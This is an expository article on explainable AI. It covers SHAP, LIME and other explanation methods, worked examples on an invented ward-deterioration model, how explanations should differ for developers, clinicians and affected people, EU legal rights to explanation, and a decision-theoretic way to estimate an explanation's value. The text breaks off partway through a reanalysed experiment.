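# Explaining AI to model developers and to domain experts: design, use and effect on decisions

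## What an AI explanation is and who reads it

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the part of AI research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. A model here means a formula or program that turns information about a case into an output, using internal numbers that a computer has worked out from past data. A prediction is the output for one case, whether it concerns the future, such as the chance that a patient will get worse, or the past, such as a fraud flag on a card payment that has already gone through. An explanation is information about why the model gave that output.

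*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), uses a wider definition that also covers how people built the system. They deliberately exclude quality from the definition, so a false or unreadable explanation still counts as an explanation. They also separate the accuracy of the explanation, which researchers usually call its faithfulness, from the accuracy of the decision. For example, a model can be wrong about a patient while the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

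Researchers have not agreed on this definition or any other. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. They found that only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve.

Engineers already faced this problem in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when they built "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules in fields such as medicine and geology. Preece, Harborne and colleagues recount in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that printing the chain of rules behind an answer was fairly easy, but developers often found these traces hard to interpret, and the specialists who used the systems did not recognise the reasoning as anything like their own. Deep neural networks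 compute with very large numbers of learned weights, so they have no chain of rules to print.

### An invented patient model

The small example below makes the later terms easier to follow. It uses an invented model, not fitted to real patients and chosen only for its easy arithmetic.

Suppose a hospital ward runs software that estimates the risk that a patient will soon deteriorate. It uses the patient's age in years, heart rate in beats per minute, and blood lactate in millimoles per litre (lactate often rises when tissues are short of oxygen). The software computes a score:

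z = −7 + 0.04 × age + 0.5 × lactate + 0.03 × heart rate

The score, z, is in log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance of deterioration divided by the chance of no deterioration. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts it into a probability. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% risk, and the software sends an alert whenever the score is 0 or higher.

For example, a patient aged 70 with a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 110 has a score of −7 + 2.8 + 2 + 3.3 = 1.1. That is a risk of 75%, so the alert goes off. A reference patient, unremarkable for the ward, is aged 60 with a lactate of 1.5 and a heart rate of 80. This patient's score is −1.45, a risk of 19%, so there is no alert. Multiplying the difference in each input by that input's weight shows what separates the two scores.

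| Input | Reference patient | This patient | Weight | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 60 | 70 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Lactate | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Heart rate | 80 | 110 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| Score z | −1.45 | 1.1 | | 2.55 |

The last column is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input (a "feature") a number for how much it moved the prediction. The three numbers sum to 2.55, exactly the gap between the two scores. They depend on the choice of reference patient, which is easy to forget when they are shown on a screen. If the reference patient were 80 years old, the same 70-year-old would get an age attribution of −0.4.

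### How SHAP and LIME work

Feature attribution is the most widely used form of AI explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, and 24 of them had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. SHAP and LIME are the common ones.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. For a linear formula whose inputs vary independently, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. This is the calculation in the table, provided the reference patient's values are the ward averages. In the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, Molnar (2025) points out that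 anyone who does this calculation by hand has already computed Shapley values.

Most models are not linear, so the gain from each feature can depend on the order in which features are added. The ward model shows this when the payoff is the risk in percent instead of the log-odds. Replacing the reference patient's lactate with the real patient's raises the risk from 19% to 45%, a gain of 26 points. If age and heart rate are replaced first, lactate raises the risk from 46% to 75%, a gain of 29 points. Neither figure is more correct than the other. SHAP averages the gain over all six possible orders, which gives about 28 points for lactate, 20 for heart rate and 8 for age. These sum to 56, the gap between 19% and 75%.

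Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only this averaging meets all three of the following conditions. The numbers must sum to the model's output. A feature absent from the case must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number must not fall. The number of feature combinations to evaluate doubles with each added feature, from eight for three features to more than a billion for thirty. SHAP software therefore usually estimates the values, often assuming that the features are independent of one another to simplify the calculation.

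*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which explains a model's output for a single case. LIME breaks the case into pieces a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of an image. It switches off random sets of pieces, runs the model on each altered copy and records the outputs. It then fits a linear formula to those outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily and limiting how many pieces the formula can include. The formula's weights are the explanation. LIME is called "model-agnostic" because it doesn't need access to the model's internal computation.

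Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a short linear formula cannot be faithful to a model whose behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained. They also give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", where switching patches of the image on and off cannot reveal that the label depends on colour. Users must also decide how similar an altered copy must be to the original case to count as near it, and Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that nobody has specified which aspect of the explanation this setting controls.

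The two methods are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular way of weighting the altered copies makes LIME's fitting procedure return Shapley values. With LIME's original rule-of-thumb weights, the attributions may not add up to the prediction.

For images, a feature attribution usually appears as a saliency map, a picture with the influential regions highlighted. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The two maps look almost the same, so a map can show which part of the image mattered without showing how the network used it.

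### Concepts, examples and counterfactuals

A concept-based explanation uses terms the field already has, such as a named sign of melanoma instead of a patch of pixels. One technique, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), requires a developer to collect images that show the concept. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes how a simple classifier then learns to distinguish the network's internal responses to those images from its responses to random ones. The direction that separates the two sets of responses represents the concept, and the software measures how sensitive the prediction is to it. A concept bottleneck model predicts the named signs first and computes its answer from them. Both methods depend on which labelled examples people supply. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that concepts defined on images from a majority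 population may mean less for minority patients whose physiology differs.

Researchers currently write more about concept-based explanations than about feature attribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 31% of the papers they counted concerned the first and 18% the second, roughly the reverse of what their survey respondents used.

An example-based explanation shows similar past cases. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of a model that classifies a tumour as malignant because, to the model, it resembles certain other tumours. The software can find similar cases by comparing the network's internal representations of them. Lipton notes that doctors already argue this way when they cite case studies to support a treatment plan. On the invented ward, the screen might show five earlier patients with similar readings and what happened to each.

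A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would have given a different output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a missed train that you would have caught if you had reached the platform 15 minutes earlier. For the ward patient, the counterfactual could be a lactate level low enough that the alert would not have gone off.

### One prediction or the whole model

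The attributions of 0.4, 1.25 and 0.9 explain the prediction for one patient, so they are a local explanation. The weights 0.04, 0.5 and 0.03 apply to every patient the software scores, so they are a global explanation, which covers the whole model. In a formula this simple, the attributions are easy to work out from the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that in a complex model, a feature with great influence overall may hardly matter in a given case, or the other way round. As a partial remedy, they pick a small, varied set of cases and show the local explanation for each.

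The ward model is also readable by design. A nurse with a calculator could repeat the whole computation, so the formula serves as the explanation. When a model is too complicated for that, developers add an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. SHAP and LIME are post-hoc methods when applied to a neural network.

Rudin thinks post-hoc explanations should not be used for high-stakes decisions. Such an explanation is typically a second, simpler model that imitates the original. The imitation cannot be perfect, or the original would be unnecessary. If the two models agree 90% of the time, a reader looking at one case does not know whether it is among the 10% where they disagree. Even when their predictions closely agree, the second model can give a false account of how the original computed them. For example, most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested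 again use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a second model could match those predictions fairly well using a rule about race.

Rudin also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest about as well.

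Lipton is less sure that supposedly readable models are easy to understand. Nobody can grasp a linear formula with thousands of terms, and its weights can be fragile. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as criminal records or laboratory results, and much weaker for language. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer readable models where feasible but note that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way.

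### Developers, domain experts and affected persons

Three groups of readers recur in work on explanation. Developers build, test or audit the model. Domain experts, such as clinicians, judges and fraud analysts, use its output in their own field and usually have no training in machine learning. Affected persons are the people the decision is about, such as patients, defendants and loan applicants. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) makes similar distinctions, with separate entries for the AI developer, the AI user and the AI subject, among others.

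The word "practitioner" is ambiguous. Ribeiro and colleagues use it for machine-learning developers who must choose between candidate models, while in medicine it means a clinician. If a paper reports that "practitioners found the explanations helpful", the word could therefore refer to either group.

A developer who sees 0.4, 1.25 and 0.9 will mostly be thinking about other patients. Lactate has the largest number, and the developer will want to know whether that is right across the ward or whether something is wrong with the data. Staff tend to order a lactate test when they are already worried, so the reading may also give the model information about their suspicion. The developer will also want to check what the software filled in for patients who had no test, and whether all the laboratories report in the same units. A laboratory that used milligrams per decilitre would send 36 instead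 of 4, and the lactate attribution would jump from 1.25 to about 17. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a real fault of this general kind, a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. Such a leak is very hard to spot in raw data and predictions, but the ID number would appear in a list of attributions. The developer can then remove the column and retrain the model.

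The doctor has one patient and cannot retrain the model. She needs to know whether the lactate is from this morning or last night, whether the heart rate of 110 is due to infection or pain, and what the model leaves out. The ward formula does not include blood pressure, but she can at least see that from a list of its three inputs. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime.

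The doctor will also want to know what to do, which the attributions don't show. They describe only how the model calculated its prediction, so it would be a mistake to read 1.25 as the benefit of lowering the lactate. Lipton retells a case where this kind of mistake could have been serious. A model predicting death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk because the hospitals that supplied the data had treated them more aggressively. A faithful attribution for asthma would have been negative. A developer might recognise that as a fault to fix, but a doctor in a hurry might find it reassuring.

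In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem arises when engineers hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model. The people who must act on it ask why one variable outranks another, how the prediction would change if they took a step available to them, and whether they can trust the data. Ribeiro and colleagues were more hopeful about such lists. In their example, a model predicts flu, and the screen lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. They considered it clear that a doctor could decide better with this list than without it, but they did not test this on doctors.

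A patient or a rejected loan applicant may also have questions. They want to know whether the decision was fair, whether they can contest it, and what they could change, whereas developers need to find bugs and clinicians need to choose treatments. Lipton wrote that an explanation meant for contesting a decision should rest on claims that could be proven false, and should come with a way to change the decision if they are.

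## Deciding whose work the explanation should serve

Before choosing between SHAP values, a saliency map and a list of similar cases, a designer needs to know who will read the explanation and what they can do after reading it. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues draw on social science to treat an explanation as an attempt to fill the gap between what a person understands and what they must understand to reach their goal. Two people with different goals have different gaps, even when they look at the same alert for the same patient.

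### Writing the specification

A designer can write down the gap before building anything, in a specification that lists who the reader is, what actions they can take, what they already know, how long they have, and the consequences of each kind of error. Below are specifications for two readers of the ward software. Both the software and the details are invented.

| | Developer deciding whether to release | Doctor deciding whether to attend |
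| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader | Data scientist at the software company | Doctor covering several wards at night |
| Actions open | Release the software, hold it back, or correct the data and retrain | Go now, ask a nurse to repeat the readings, or finish with the current patient first |
| Already knows | The formula and the training data, but not when ward staff order lactate tests | Medicine and the patient's notes, but not log-odds or where the weights came from |
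| Time | Two weeks | About a minute |
| Cost of a wrong "yes" | A faulty model repeats its error on patient after patient until someone notices | A stable patient takes 15 minutes that another patient needed |
| Cost of a wrong "no" | The ward goes without useful alerts for some weeks longer | Treatment starts late, and the patient may die |

Writing down how bad each kind of error is can reveal a problem that no explanation would fix. The software sends an alert at a 50% risk, which makes sense only if a missed deterioration is exactly as bad as a wasted visit. Suppose the hospital considers it three times as bad. A visit is then worthwhile whenever three times the chance of deterioration exceeds the chance of no deterioration, which happens at any risk above 25%. A patient aged 70 with a lactate of 2 and a heart rate of 95 has a 41% risk, so a visit would be worthwhile, but the software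 sends no alert and the doctor sees no explanation.

The specification also helps when two desirable qualities conflict. Liao and colleagues list the qualities that researchers ask of explanations, including completeness (covering everything the model uses) and compactness (giving only what is necessary). If the ward model had 60 inputs, the doctor could read the three largest attributions in the minute she has, but the developer would want all 60, since a leaked patient ID might rank fourth. They also suggest that a layperson might accept a somewhat less faithful explanation if it were shorter, while an engineer looking for a fault would not. They seem right about people's preferences, but a simplification can badly mislead a doctor too, so the explanation specified in her column still needs to be accurate.

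### Ways of classifying readers

Readers who never come to the design meeting are harder to think of than the doctor and the developer, and researchers have proposed several classification schemes that help. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts people into six roles by their relationship to the system. On the ward, the roles are roughly as follows:

| Role | On the ward | What they want |
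| --- | --- | --- |
| Creator | The software company and the doctors who advised it | To improve the model |
| Operator | The nurse who enters the readings | To enter the right data and pass on useful information |
| Executor | The doctor | To make a good decision |
| Decision-subject | The patient | To know why, and perhaps to challenge the decision |
| Data-subject | Earlier patients whose records trained the model | To know how their data affects other people |
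| Examiner | A medical regulator or hospital auditor | To test the system or investigate a failure |

The most useful distinction is between operator and executor. In a bank, senior staff have often settled in advance what happens at each score, though the employee who talks to the applicant may appear to decide on the loan. Tomsett and colleagues therefore count the employee as an operator and the senior staff as the executors. The employee needs an explanation she can pass on to the applicant. One designed to improve her judgement would be wasted, because she has no decision to make.

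They found medicine harder and disagreed about who the executor is when software recommends a treatment. The doctor chooses which options to offer and answers to the regulator, but the patient, or a parent if the patient is a child, decides whether to go ahead. They also point out that people in different roles can want incompatible things. A loan applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender may worry that applicants who understand the score will game it.

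Preece and colleagues, the same team, instead sorted people by their reasons for wanting an explanation. Developers want to test and debug an application. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work in general. Ethicists, a group that includes lawyers, journalists and politicians, want assurance that a system is fair and that someone is accountable for it. Users want help deciding whether to act on an output, or justifying what they did.

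Preece and colleagues borrow a distinction from software engineering between verification, which means checking that a system was built correctly, and validation, which means checking that it was the right system to build. They associate developers and theorists with verification, and users and ethicists with validation, though they admit they risk overgeneralising. They also observe that users, unlike the other communities, generally don't write papers about explanation. Most of the literature on users' needs is therefore written by people in the other communities.

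"Users" is also a very wide category. In Preece and colleagues' insurance example, it includes the employee who runs the tool, the director of the company and the customers who buy the policies. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to role-based schemes on these grounds. A scheme that calls everyone who receives a model's output a "consumer" groups doctors with patients, although they probably need different explanations. The label "executor" doesn't separate them either, since both make decisions. Such schemes also tie each need to one role, treating debugging, for example, as something only developers do. They present roles as fairly fixed, although a person's needs change as she gets used to a model.

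Suresh and colleagues also criticize schemes that rank people from novice to expert, because a single scale leaves out what people know from experience and ignores knowledge that carries over from one field to another. They cite interviews in which medical staff with no AI training already understood, from other clinical technology, that a model's output would not be perfect.

Their alternative describes what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (learned from lived experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the field the data comes from, or the wider setting, such as the hospital or the society around it. Needs have three levels. The top level consists of two long-term goals, understanding and trust. The middle level has seven objectives: improving the model, complying with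 rules, acting on an output, justifying an action, understanding how one's data is used, learning about the field, and contesting a decision. The bottom level consists of specific tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. The same task can serve several objectives.

On the ward, this scheme includes the nurse, whom the two columns above leave out. She may know nothing about log-odds but know that night staff order a lactate test only when a patient looks ill. The developer needs this personal knowledge of the field to interpret the lactate weight. A role-based scheme would class her as an operator who needs help entering data, but under Suresh and colleagues' scheme she can help debug the model, so the developer's explanation should be readable to her too.

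However, the scheme doesn't tell a designer what to build. Suresh and colleagues deliberately leave out specific methods because the same method may suit one reader and not another. They tested the scheme by coding 58 papers and found it broad enough to describe the people and needs in them, but they did not test whether designers who use it produce better explanations.

All three schemes came mostly from reading and discussion. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. They turned the answers into a "playbook" that lists, for each role, what people want explained, whom they need access to, and what an explainer should be careful about. For instance, programme managers wanted access to vendors they could trust, and developers to people experienced in the work the AI was for.

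All but two of the 18 people had worked in more than one role, though Hoffman and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that all of them had. Four described themselves as end users although their main job was something else. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people take on roles for a time and that a role doesn't identify a fixed group. They doubt that anyone can assign one form of explanation to each role. Some people in different roles wanted the same things explained in the same way.

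Only about half of the participants expressed interest in explanations. They spoke more often about other people's need for explanations than about their own. Many were more curious about the data than about how the model worked, and asked what data the model had learned from and whether it matched the cases in front of them. Several preferred to experiment, which one described as asking "If I change x, what's going to change in the model?" Others went to the engineer who had built the system.

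The 18 interviewees had postgraduate degrees, several were trained in computing, mathematics or human factors, and the interviews averaged 23 minutes. A doctor with one minute at night cannot explore the software or call its developer. The finding about overlapping roles probably applies better to doctors. A senior doctor may answer alerts, train junior colleagues to use the software and sit on the committee that decides whether to renew the contract. The specification should have a separate column for each task, because the actions, time and costs differ.

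### Who reads explanations in practice

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), the first broad study of what organisations do with explanations, found that organisations mostly kept them in-house. The study interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Roughly 20 interviewees were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described what their organisations had deployed, and most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry.

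Of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues tabulate, five gave explanations to machine-learning engineers and three to domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. None gave them to the people the decisions were about. Some executives wanted explanations because their organisation's AI principles called for them, and at times this became a formality.

The organisations had reasons for not showing explanations more widely. They tended to treat a domain expert's judgement as the standard of a correct explanation, and the software's explanations often differed from it, partly because models pick up correlations with no causal basis. An engineer can use such a mismatch to help find a fault, but a customer would only see a strange reason. Some explanations took too long to compute while a user waited, and some risked revealing private training data. Bhatt and colleagues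 also found that organisations had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation, and a written specification is meant to provide one.

That picture is about seven years old, and the interviews came from organisations interested enough in responsible AI to join a group devoted to it. Later studies examined the broad categories in more detail. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) divides the people involved into model builders, breakers and consumers, and describes how their work changes from planning a model to building and deploying it. The breakers, who look for a model's weaknesses, include domain experts and product managers as well as auditors. This supports Suresh and colleagues' point that finding faults isn't only a developer's job.

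Several years later, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems at 11 companies, nine of them German, for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*. Data scientists used SHAP and LIME to explain models to technical and legal colleagues, but they still had no standard method for end users. Ten of the 14 named communication with non-technical people as a difficulty, and seven named the lack of standard approaches. Habiba and colleagues interviewed only the people doing the explaining, so the study doesn't show whether end users wanted the explanations they got.

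Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, come closer to those readers. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 finance professionals, mostly European, including executives, developers and regulators. One participant had shown SHAP plots to a bank's business team, who could not follow them because they were used to regression coefficients, the fixed weights of a simpler model. The participant translated the plots by hand, labelling each input's effect simply as linear, inverse or complex. The difficulty came from a mismatch with how the team already read models rather than from a lack of numeracy, so the specification should record what readers know as well as what they lack.

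The time available varied even more than the knowledge. One participant in development could start a job in the evening and collect the answer in the morning. Investigators of financial crime had one to three days to clear a case. Staff serving customers had strict time limits, and one participant thought nobody would use a tool that took an hour to respond. Another participant described making explanations more technical the further back someone traced a decision. The end user might be told only that the balance was too low, while an auditor would need to know how the system reached the decision.

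Language models have added organisations to the chain between a developer and an end user. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people at ten companies, including lawyers, product managers and interface designers, whom earlier work had mostly left out. They describe a company that builds a product on another firm's model and sells it to a third. The seller's lawyers need to know whether the model's training data was properly licensed, so an attribution for one output would be useless to them. It would help the buyer's quality team, who need to know why the product gives particular outputs.

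Of the participants, 53% wanted to know about design decisions behind the model, and 47% wanted the system's rationale for an output. But Balayn and colleagues warn against basing a specification, or a law, solely on what people ask for. Several organisations that deployed AI admitted that they did not know what harm it could do, so they could not ask for information about it. Quality testers wanted to learn about the end users so that they could test the model properly, but they had no access to those users because of their position in the chain. A designer who interviews the ward doctor will hear about what the doctor has already noticed. If nobody has told the doctor that laboratories may report lactate in different units, she won't ask for the units.

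### What European law requires

Regulators and auditors need formal, thorough documents, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that this can conflict with the simplicity end users want. European law deals with part of this conflict by giving different readers different rights. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For the ward software, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital.

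Article 13 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make those systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The deployer here is the hospital as an organisation. A provider could therefore satisfy Article 13 with a good manual that the doctor has no time to open at night, and the hospital would still have to work out what to show on her screen.

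Article 86, headed *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, is for people affected by decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. These are the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment, except critical infrastructure systems. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand that the deployer give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A list of feature attributions would probably not be enough, because it doesn't show whether a human reviewed the score or could have overruled it.

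The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a separate right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that right in February 2025 (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, but telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might. If the company that calculated the score claimed trade secrets, it had to show them to the authority or court, which would weigh the company's interest against the customer's.

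Under the ruling, a complete and faithful formula, which is close to ideal for a developer, can by itself leave the affected person without an adequate explanation. The two rights also cover different situations. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions concerns those made solely by machine, while Article 86 still applies when a human makes the decision using the AI's output.

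In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, but the sections that contain Article 13 apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside those sections, so on the wording it already applies. However, the postponed sections also contain Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, so a deployer might argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 yet. A deployer that does accept a request may also lack the information to answer it, because Article 13 doesn't require the provider to supply it until December 2027.

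The ward software would probably count as a medical device, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for AI in such products. From then on, the hospital could expect information from the software company under Article 13. But Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient whom the doctor did not attend would have no right to an explanation under the Act unless the software also falls under one of the uses listed there.

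## Checking in advance whether an explanation could help

A specification that lists the reader's actions and how much harm each error does contains much of what a designer needs to estimate the most an explanation could improve decisions. If that improvement is close to nothing, there is little point in building the explanation or recruiting doctors to test it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, base this estimate on decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. A longer version, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), contains the proofs and most of the examples.

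They start from a decision problem with four parts:

- the actions open to the reader
- the states, meaning the possible facts the reader is unsure about
- the utility, a score for each combination of action and state
- the probability of each state

They then list the signals, which are whatever the reader can see when deciding, such as the patient's record, the model's prediction and the explanation.

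Next they imagine an ideal reader, who knows exactly how often each signal goes with each state and always picks the action with the highest expected score. For signals V, this reader's average score is

R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

where v is a particular signal, a an action, s the state and u the utility. Nobody who sees only the same signals can do better on average, so R(V) is a ceiling for real readers.

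### A biopsy example

One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of patients have the disease, and that a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, while skipping the biopsy always scores 0.5. With no information about individual patients, the doctor would average 0.3 by doing a biopsy on everyone and 0.5 by doing none, so the best possible average is 0.5.

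Now a model reads each patient's scan and flags 30% of patients, of whom 80% are ill. A biopsy on a flagged patient has an expected score of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for leaving the patient alone. Only about 9% of the other patients are ill, so the doctor should leave them alone. The best expected score becomes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, so the flag raises it by 0.09.

The software company then adds a heatmap showing which part of the scan led to the flag. Assume for now that the flag already captures everything the scan can reveal about the disease. A reader who uses the flag fully will still biopsy only the flagged patients, so the score stays at 0.59.

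These values depend heavily on the utility assigned to each outcome. In another version of the example, Hullman and colleagues deduct 100 points for an unnecessary biopsy, 10 for skipping a biopsy and nothing for a biopsy that finds disease. A biopsy is then worthwhile only if the risk of disease is above 90%. A flag that is right 80% of the time would never justify a biopsy, so it would be worth nothing, however well the software explained it.

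People may disagree about the scores. For example, doctors may consider a missed illness worse in a younger patient. Hullman and colleagues suggest recalculating the value for every threshold at which a reader might switch from one action to the other, and reporting the lowest result. They accept that some decisions don't fit the method, such as investing in an unusual start-up, where past data may be a poor guide.

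An explanation can also change what someone considers a good decision. A reader of *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman's blog post about the method, gave the example of a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made her job less secure. The officer might approve the loan anyway, which would count as a worse decision if the score measured only repayment. Hullman agreed that a fuller account of explanations should cover such cases.

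### Why an ideal reader gains nothing from an explanation

The heatmap's lack of value is an instance of a general theorem. Hullman and colleagues prove that if an explanation is computed from the input and the prediction, an ideal reader who already has both gains nothing from it:

R(input, prediction, explanation) = R(input, prediction)

The explanation cannot lower an ideal reader's score, because the reader can ignore it. It cannot raise the score either, because an ideal reader who wasn't given the explanation could work it out from the input and the prediction. Formally, the result follows from a theorem about comparing sources of information that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953.

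Explanations may still be useful despite the theorem. Its argument also implies that an ideal reader who has the input gains nothing from the prediction, since the model computes it from the input. Real doctors can't extract everything from a scan, so both the prediction and the explanation might help them. Any benefit has to come from this difference between real readers and the ideal one.

Some readers also have not seen all of the model's input. If the night doctor has not opened the patient's chart, she learns something new from a list of attributions that mentions a lactate of 4. She would learn the same thing from a screen that displayed the lactate reading.

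Hullman and colleagues describe several ways readers fall short of the ideal. Some cannot see the input clearly, such as a doctor who cannot make out a faint sign on a scan. An explanation helps such a doctor if it is easier to relate to the disease than the scan is. Others know the odds but choose erratically, perhaps because they are short of time. They can judge whether the prediction is likely to be right by comparing the highlighted features with what they would expect. A reader who knows nothing about the subject cannot make that comparison and would need to be told how likely the prediction is to be correct.

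These are hypotheses about readers, which an experiment would have to test. Hullman and colleagues want anyone who proposes a new explanation method to state such a hypothesis and name the task the method should improve.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman distinguish three kinds of value. The theoretical value is how much better an ideal reader does with the input than with only the overall probabilities. The human-complementary value is how much the input adds for an ideal reader who already knows what people would decide unaided. The behavioural value is how much real people's average score changes when they get the explanation.

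To continue the biopsy example, suppose doctors working alone choose 30% of patients for a biopsy, and 60% of those are ill. The doctors look for the same sign as the model but sometimes miss it or see it when it isn't there.

| Basis for the decision | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Overall probabilities, used ideally | 0.50 |
| Doctors' unaided choices, used ideally | 0.53 |
| Doctors who see the flag, measured in an experiment | 0.55 |
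| Doctors who see the flag and the heatmap, measured in an experiment | 0.57 |
| The scan, used ideally | 0.59 |

The theoretical value is 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09. The human-complementary value is 0.59 − 0.53 = 0.06, because the doctors already use some of what the scan shows. The behavioural value of the heatmap is 0.57 − 0.55 = 0.02, which is half of the 0.04 that the doctors were still missing when they had only the flag.

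The behavioural value can be negative if the heatmap misleads people. It can also exceed the theoretical value. For example, doctors who biopsied everyone would score 0.3, and a heatmap that persuaded them to biopsy no one would raise their score by 0.2.

A designer can calculate the first two values before anyone sees an explanation, using only past cases with known outcomes and a record of what people decided. If either is small, Hullman and colleagues see little reason to continue. Measuring the behavioural value takes a controlled experiment with the intended readers.

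The theoretical value alone can be misleading. In a house-pricing task, Hullman and colleagues found that knowing a home's age, number of bedrooms and building material would cut an ideal reader's average error by about 24 percentage points, but by only 9 points if the reader already had people's own price estimates. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly distinguishes a signal's value when used optimally from how people actually use it. Improving a model on a standard benchmark makes it more valuable by itself, but its value as an assistant depends on how useful its output is in combination with what the person already knows.

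Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, estimate the human-complementary value from data by training one program to predict the truth from people's decisions alone and another to predict it from those decisions plus the new signal. They choose the best action under each prediction and compare the average scores. They also adapt SHAP to chart which features affect how much a prediction adds to what people already use. In an experiment with online workers, showing this chart alongside ordinary SHAP reduced errors more than showing SHAP alone. The calculation can therefore help people design an explanation as well as decide whether to build one.

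The ceiling is hard to estimate for images and text. Every scan is different, so a program that treated each one as a separate signal could match every past case to its outcome and appear perfect. Hullman and colleagues therefore group similar cases, and accept a grouping only if it scores almost as well on data held back for checking. Grouping discards detail, so doctors who see the full scans in the later experiment could in principle beat a ceiling calculated from the groups.

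### Two experiments reanalysed

Hullman and colleagues applied the method to two published experiments with very different results. In the first, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), online workers had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that other workers had been paid to write. People working alone were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time.

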